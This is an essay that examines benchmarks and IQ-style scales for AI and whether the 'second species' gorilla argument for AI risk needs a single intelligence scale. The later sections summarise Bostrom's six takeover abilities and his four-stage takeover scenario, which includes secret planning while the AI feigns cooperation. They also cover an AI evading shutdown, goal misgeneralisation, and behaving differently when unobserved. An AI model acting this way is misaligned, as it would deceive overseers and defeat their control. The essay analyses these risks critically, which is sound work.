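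Zenil's team tested whether language models could predict and generate short sequences, and whether they could work back from data to its cause. Some newer models did worse than the versions they replaced. He thinks this is because companies train models to do well on tests designed around human abilities, which makes the models seem intelligent without making them intelligent.

That is possible, but the companies may also have improved abilities that SuperARC doesn't measure. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether models with higher SuperARC scores do better at other things, such as scientific work. Bostrom set the same requirement for IQ.

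Zenil also defines a superintelligence as "flawless" at finding the key features of data and predicting whatever can be predicted, a standard he says no human meets. A model could fall far short of this standard and still be well ahead of humans. He told Nautilus that he wasn't trying to test social intelligence, which he thinks people may be better at, so even a test that avoids human standards depends on what someone chooses to leave out.

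### Two graphs of AI progress

People often track AI progress with one of two numbers. Epoch AI combines the results of about 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a time horizon of two hours doesn't mean that a model can do two hours of any job.

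Epoch's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in 2025, an increase of less than a fifth. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, a factor of about 60, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from 2026, shows that the two measures have nearly the same formula. Both are forms of item response theory:

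Epoch: expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*(capability − difficulty))

METR: chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*(log of time horizon − log of task length))

Here *s* controls how sharply success falls as the tasks get harder. METR's formula has the logarithm of the time horizon where Epoch's has capability. Adding a fixed amount to a logarithm multiplies the original number by a fixed factor, so a steady rise in Epoch's capability measure appears as repeated doubling of METR's time horizon. The essay estimates that the time horizon doubles each time a model completes about 6% more of METR's tasks.

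Neither graph therefore shows whether AI is improving steadily or explosively. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If we read the time horizon as an amount of ability, we get the strange result that this one update, a gain of 426 minutes, was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The essay suggests that the doubling occurs because the time a person needs tends to multiply as a task gets harder for them. METR's staff finished some tasks from their own code about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired for comparison, but few people would call the staff ten times as intelligent. The skilled people METR timed would have a time horizon of only about an hour and a half. Hardly anyone believes that Opus 4.6 was eight times as good as they were, as this measure implies.

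Epoch's index avoids these results, but its equal steps depend on the curve Epoch chose. Another curve fits the data about as well and would change some of the gaps between models. The index's numbers are also a matter of convention, and an earlier version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 instead of 150. The index is good evidence that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but not that the 24-point gap between them is the same size as another 24-point gap on the scale.

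METR's measure and Epoch's index both began to rise faster in 2024. The essay argues that the tests themselves may have caused this, so the two measures may not be independent evidence that progress sped up. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while its longer ones require many. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step task about 35% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it about 60% of the time. Once models reached the longer tasks, small improvements therefore produced larger gains. Epoch's index also gained many reasoning benchmarks at around the time that companies released models trained to reason. The essay describes this evidence as far from conclusive, and a real acceleration could have produced much the same data.

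Chimpanzees and chickens can't read, so both would score zero on nearly every benchmark in the index and on every METR task. These measures could show that both animals are below every model, but they couldn't show how far below, or rank the chimpanzee against the chicken.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that a better test won't solve this problem. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Both come in degrees, but there is no correct list of goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. They say that if one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another equally plausible model will give it a very different score.

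Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI can combine superhuman skills with mistakes that hardly any person would make. For example, researchers can make an image classifier confidently name the wrong object by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken this as proof that such systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

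The argument applies equally to enthusiasts and sceptics. Neither a high IQ score nor one absurd mistake shows whether an AI has the other abilities of a person with that score. This caution is sensible, particularly since AI systems often stop making a given mistake soon after it becomes well known.

*Let's stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 post, argues that humans and AI can't be placed on one scale because no human has AI's mixture of abilities. In its example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269, although the same model could write computer code and use dozens of languages. Several readers disagreed. One reported that OpenAI's o3 wrote exactly 269 words. Another expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, which would make the simple graph accurate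 enough.

That reader's point is the best defence of a single scale, and it doesn't require anyone to find the correct weights. Suppose a person scores 60 on language and 60 on vision, and an AI scores 90 and 30. With equal weights they tie, and with any other weights one of them is ahead. If the AI improves to 95 and 70, it is ahead whatever the weights are. Its lead could be anything from 10 to 35 points, depending on the weights, but the rough ranking would be true and might be all someone needs to decide whether to worry.

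Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our minds and AI work differently. They may be right, but a few advantages wouldn't keep us from ranking low if they were in things that hardly anybody cares about. Their argument is strongest when each side is better at many important things, as has been true of humans and AI in recent years.

Defenders of a single scale can also point out that one number already predicts a good deal about language models. A model that scores well on most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index will probably do well on a new one, which is useful to a company choosing a model. However, the prediction relies on language models being similar, and it would be much less reliable for a person or a chess program.

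### IQ points for computing power

One 2026 proposal for linking the human IQ scale to AI uses effective compute, a measure of the calculation used to train a model that counts better training methods as extra calculation. Among people, the chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. Among AI systems, scores on a typical benchmark rise by about that much when effective compute grows tenfold. The proposal therefore equates a tenfold increase in effective compute with about 50 IQ points.

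If each tenfold increase in compute added 50 IQ points, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases (900 / 50). Bostrom's imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455 would take 127, and 10^127 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Extremely high IQs might then be physically impossible to reach, at least by adding compute.

But the number of IQ points gained per tenfold increase in effective compute is very uncertain. The proposal gives a range of 25 to 100, so an IQ of 1,000 could take anywhere from 9 to 36 such increases. Lott's results imply an even lower rate, since language models have gained only 15 to 20 IQ points a year while effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. According to the proposal, this is an underestimate because some parts of an IQ test are much harder for models than for people. That may be true, but this difference is also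 a reason to doubt that people and models belong on the same scale.

The comparison also matches a single IQ question with a whole benchmark, whose designers decide how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they add some very easy and some very hard questions, a model will need more compute to raise its score from 10% to 90%, and the exchange rate will change even though neither people nor AI systems have changed.

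Researchers could test the idea more directly by giving the same unpublished questions to people and to models trained with different amounts of compute. They could check whether the questions have the same order of difficulty for both groups, and whether success on each question rises at the same rate. If so, people and language models could share a scale for that kind of question. To add chimpanzees, the researchers would need tasks that chimpanzees can also attempt, such as remembering where someone hid food.

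## Does the warning about superintelligence depend on ranking animals by intelligence?

People also use animals to argue that superintelligence would be dangerous, whenever it arrives. In KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015), a radio interview, Bostrom said that intelligence makes humans very powerful compared with other animals. The fate of the gorillas depends on us, he explained, but not because we have stronger muscles or sharper claws. He said machines that exceeded human intelligence "could be very powerful relative to us" in the same way. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom, notes that he sometimes contrasts humans, who dominate the planet, with gorillas, which are close to extinction. Hinton's advice to ask a chicken relies on much the same contrast.

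The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the "second species" argument and considers it the most succinct argument for AI risk. He summarizes it as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", but says it is "very far from airtight logic".

### Writing the argument out

With the steps spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Humans control the fate of gorillas and chickens.
2. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent.
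3. Machines may come to exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed gorillas or chickens.
4. So machines may come to control the fate of humans.

We can see whether one species controls another without an intelligence test. People keep chickens in pens and decide whether to clear the forests where gorillas live. Their control isn't complete. For example, an Ebola outbreak killed an estimated 5,000 gorillas in one part of the Republic of Congo in 2002 and 2003. But Bostrom claims in *Superintelligence* only that the fate of the gorillas depends more on us than on them, which is true.

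Explaining this control by intelligence is more ambitious, but it requires only some mental difference that accounts for it. If humans can forge steel and plan a hunt for next month, and gorillas can't, it doesn't matter how many points of intelligence separate them. It also matters little here if much of human power comes from culture. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom credited our brains with the social organisation and accumulated advances behind modern civilisation.

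Only the claim about machines requires measured distances, because "by as much as" compares the sizes of two gaps. That comparison needs a scale with equal steps that covers gorillas, humans and machines, and no IQ test, brain measurement or AI benchmark provides one.

Defenders can drop the comparison of gaps and say only that machines may become more intelligent than humans, as Bostrom does in the interview. But this argument assumes that the more intelligent party controls the less intelligent one, and there are exceptions. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 post for a group reading Bostrom's book, quotes one from a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had suggested that a supercomputer might compare with a human as a human does with a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has thousands of times as many neurons as a mouse,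 but elephants don't control mice.

Elephants don't control mice, because they can't build traps, organise a campaign or do anything else that would give them control. They presumably don't want control either. Anyone who thinks machines will differ from elephants in this respect needs to say what the machines will be able to do.

### How does intelligence become power?

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, criticizes the podcast guest who explains superintelligence by asking listeners to imagine being an animal such as a gorilla. He argues that the comparison helps them picture helplessness but doesn't establish which capacities would make us helpless. The guest would have to explain what the machine can accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Instead, Brock says, the guest goes from a machine that is better at some task to one that is "generally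 smarter", and then to one that can pursue a future of its own choosing, without arguing for either step.

Brock grants that software connected to important systems can do destructive work. He also insists that a program can choose actions that lead to an outcome without feeling any concern for it. He is probably right, but this doesn't weaken the warning, which is about what a machine might do. A machine could do harm without wanting to, just as a chess program can beat a person without wanting to win.

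In another essay on his site, Notes from the Circus, Brock objects to treating intelligence as a quantity. He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that amounts of a real quantity are made up of smaller amounts, as lengths are, and that psychologists had assigned numbers to minds without first showing that this was true of what they were measuring. Brock compares intelligence scores to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. The steps on that scale are uneven, since corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

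This is a good objection to Son's "10,000 times", but it is weaker against the gorilla argument, which needs only a ranking. A diamond will scratch corundum whether or not anyone knows how much harder it is. If minds could be ranked in the same way, by who gets their way against whom, a machine's rank would be enough to predict who wins.

But ranking animals by their ability to achieve goals would make the argument circular. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked him whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. On this definition, humans control gorillas because humans are more intelligent, but that only means humans are better at achieving their goals. Anyone who then says that machines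 may become more intelligent than us has assumed the conclusion that they could control us.

Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He cites Richard Trevithick as someone who was brilliant but not powerful. Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Patel concludes that training AI to be very good at tasks like coding won't necessarily make it powerful. He expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

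Some of his readers replied that people are too alike in intelligence for comparisons among them to tell us much about machines. They have a point. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball player scores most, yet hardly any short people become professionals. But this reply assumes that the human range is narrow, which is another claim about distances. Another reader, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, avoids that assumption by arguing that an AI can copy itself and transfer its memories, so it may be able to assemble a large group of collaborators without winning anybody's trust.

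People might also hand power over. In *Control Inversion*, which Jack Clark discusses in his newsletter Import AI (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will absorb power instead of granting it. If Patel is right that power depends on authority, an AI could become powerful because managers and officials delegate one decision after another to it. That could happen even if the AI were only slightly better than they are, or just cheaper.

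### Supersized machines and clever chimpanzees

In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, an April Fools' Day paper, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parodied a more extreme argument, that no machine can exceed human-level intelligence because nobody can define it. They gave seven "proofs" that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, since it could refer to height, weight, volume, or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and any machine will be larger than us on some measures and smaller on others. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". They also argue that people have no maximum size, because anyone can stand on a chair.

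The joke works because cargo ships exist and are bigger than people on every measure anybody uses, so we don't need an official definition of size to call them bigger. A machine could likewise be so much better than us at so many things that the choice of measure wouldn't matter.

The parody is a good answer to anyone who argues that something is impossible because it is hard to define, but Brock doesn't argue that. He asks how a difference in intelligence turns into power, and a similar question arises about size. A parade balloon can be larger than a lorry, but stepping in front of the lorry is much more dangerous because of its weight and speed, so "largeness" doesn't explain the danger.

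Daniel Reeves quotes the parody in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a July 2025 post in the newsletter AGI Friday. He is answering the objection that you can't give every creature and machine an IQ and rank them. He first proposes that AI reaches human level when we can no longer find ways in which it is less capable than people. He says that date may be hard to identify, but so is the day when a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

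Reeves then admits that even adult humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way. One reader of *Let's stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* gives the example of finding a good path through the trees, which a chimpanzee would probably do better than an athletic man. Reeves's better argument is that such advantages don't protect chimpanzees. Humans can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the Moon, and chimpanzees survive because we let them. Being good at finding a path through the trees doesn't stop a logging company from cutting them down. So even if Schwitzgebel is right that people will keep some advantages over AI, those advantages may not keep us safe.

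The advantages humans keep over an AI might still protect people if the AI depends on those advantages, or if people can use them to resist. People run the power stations and chip factories that AI systems need, whereas humans have never needed chimpanzees to run anything. One of Reeves's commenters also expects an AI attempting something really big to run into trouble with tasks it does badly. The commenter thinks this will make events look stranger than most people imagine, but doesn't think it will remove the danger.

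### Bostrom's list of abilities

Besides the gorilla example, Bostrom uses a list of strategic tasks, which he prefers to IQ. It covers six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. The first two columns of the table follow the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, and the last gives a result that would be good evidence of each ability.

| Ability | What an AI could use it for | Good evidence of the ability |
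|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more capable | It builds a better successor without help from human researchers |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals despite opposition | It outplans experienced organisations for months while they are trying to stop it |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support and escaping human control | It changes what people do, even when others argue against it |
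| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power | It breaks into networks that skilled teams are actively defending |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance | It develops working technology that rival laboratories can't |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else | Its businesses outcompete those that people run |

Bostrom calls one of these abilities a "superpower" only if the AI substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. That standard is much higher than beating one person, even Einstein, and it doesn't involve any comparison with animals. Some of the abilities can produce others. An AI that is excellent at AI research might give itself social skills, and one that earns enough money could pay for research.

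*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, another post, suggests a somewhat lower standard, that of being better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. It describes this as a range of skills, such as predicting how people will behave and persuading them, rather than a single capability. Leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have these skills, though few of them are known for solving abstract puzzles.

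Brock's complaint is therefore a fairer criticism of podcast guests than of Bostrom's book, which tries to explain how an AI's abilities could give it power. Bostrom describes a takeover in four stages. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of the work of improving itself and acquires whichever of the six abilities it lacks. Next it makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to cooperate. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Bostrom is describing what could happen, and people might interrupt the takeover at any stage.

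One member of the reading group feared an AI so good at trading shares that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another answered that the world would shut the stock markets permanently before it let one trader become that dominant. Money is useful only while other people accept it, so the AI would also need to be persuasive, or quick enough to spend the money before anyone reacted.

### The argument without the animals

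Richard Ngo came close to stating the whole warning in these terms in 2020. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he argues that AIs will eventually be more capable than us at the types of tasks by which we keep control of the world. If they don't want to obey us, he says, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In his *AGI safety from first principles* conclusion, he treats the goals of such systems as separate premises. The animals can then drop out of the argument:

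1. People keep control of their future by planning, persuading, doing research, producing things and protecting the systems they rely on.
2. AI systems may become much better than organised groups of people at enough of these tasks.
3. Some of those systems may act on goals that conflict with what people want.
4. People may fail to prevent this, or to notice and correct it in time.
5. So AI systems may come to control the fate of humans.

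Someone could accept every step of the argument or reject any of them, whether or not they think chimpanzees and chickens can be ranked on one scale of intelligence.

History provides some evidence that such abilities can bring control. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of many thousands nearby. Nobody has shown that the Spanish were more intelligent than the Inca. They had steel, horses, guns and a plan, and the Inca had recently suffered an epidemic and a civil war. Differences in technology and planning can evidently matter a great deal, though the Spanish were also very lucky.

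Bostrom's comparison with horses in Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* is about productivity. Carriages and ploughs at first made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million in the early 1950s. Tractors aren't more intelligent than horses, but they did the work more cheaply, and the owners decided what happened to the horses.

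Researchers need tests like those in the table to find out whether AI can outdo organised groups. Games provide some evidence. In 2022 Meta's Cicero program played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. But Patel warns that games like Diplomacy isolate strategic reasoning, while real power depends much more on trust and authority. A harder test would allow the human players to call in help, change the rules or refuse to play.

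Researchers can look for conflicting goals by testing a system in situations where what it was trained to do differs from what its makers intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end. It still played well but pursued a goal its trainers hadn't intended. The program was small, so the result is only weak evidence about more capable systems. A powerful system that behaved well in tests but differently when it seemed that nobody was checking would be more worrying.

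The last uncertainty is whether people could respond in time. In the KVPR interview, Bostrom said that pulling the plug is possible today, but asked where the off switch to the Internet is. He also expected a machine as smart as a person to anticipate our actions and take countermeasures. A company could test this by running drills in which staff try to detect and shut down a misbehaving system, and measure how much essential work would stop if they succeeded. If shutdowns kept working against increasingly capable systems, the warning would become less persuasive.

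### Assumptions that come with the gorilla

We can't infer an AI's goals from its intelligence rank, though people who imagine themselves as the gorilla may also assume that a more intelligent party will want to dominate. Bostrom himself argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. The Oxford Martin School quotes him as saying there is "no reason to think" such machines would have human-friendly goals by default. He expects many different goals to lead to trouble because money, computing power and staying switched on would help an AI achieve nearly all of them. He may be right, but the comparison with gorillas is not evidence for this.

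Gorillas do show that a more powerful party can do harm without hostility. A speaker in a Big Think interview points out that humans never conspired against gorillas but don't care about them enough. People clear forests for farms and mines, and the gorillas lose their homes. When people do care, the outcome can change. The number of mountain gorillas has grown from about 620 in the late 1980s to more than 1,000, largely because of rangers and vets, even though the gap in intelligence between gorillas and humans hasn't narrowed.

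Another assumption is that a more able party will treat a less able one as humans treat chickens. But people don't treat animals according to their mental ability. They commonly farm pigs for meat and keep dogs as pets, although pigs do well on some tests of problem solving. In 2009 Donald Broom and colleagues gave pigs a few hours to get used to a mirror, then showed them a food bowl visible only in the mirror. Seven of the eight pigs went round a barrier to the real bowl, in an average of 23 seconds. In 2021 Paula Pérez Fraga and colleagues gave pet pigs and pet dogs the same food puzzle. The pigs solved it faster, though the reason may be that they are better at moving things with their snouts. Dogs are better at following human gestures.

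These results can't explain why people in many countries let dogs sleep on their beds but slaughter pigs, well over a billion a year worldwide. Dogs have lived with us for thousands of years, and people have bred them to be good company. Custom and law matter too. South Korea's parliament voted in January 2024 to ban the dog meat trade from 2027, though dogs were no more intelligent than before. People also look after newborn babies, who can do less than a pig on almost any test.

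An animal's mental ability sometimes affects how humans treat it. New Zealand restricted experiments on great apes in 1999, after campaigners stressed how similar their minds are to ours. But kinship, affection, usefulness and habit usually matter more, so even a perfect ranking of species wouldn't predict how an AI would treat us. How well dogs have fared isn't very reassuring either, because humans chose which dogs to breed and could have chosen differently.

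The gorilla comparison also leaves out the fact that people are building the machines, whereas gorillas had no say in how humans turned out. Bostrom acknowledges this difference in the interview, saying that our great advantage is that "We get to create the AI." He adds that with superintelligence we would need to get it right on the first try.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to thinking of AI as a rival species. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their complaint that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species". They see AI as a normal technology, like electricity, which makes it easier to remember that people decide what to train a system to do, what to connect it to and whether to build it at all. But some AI systems make plans, which electricity doesn't do. People can also make these decisions badly. People built the program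 that ran past the coin, too, and a company that decides to wait can't make its competitors wait.
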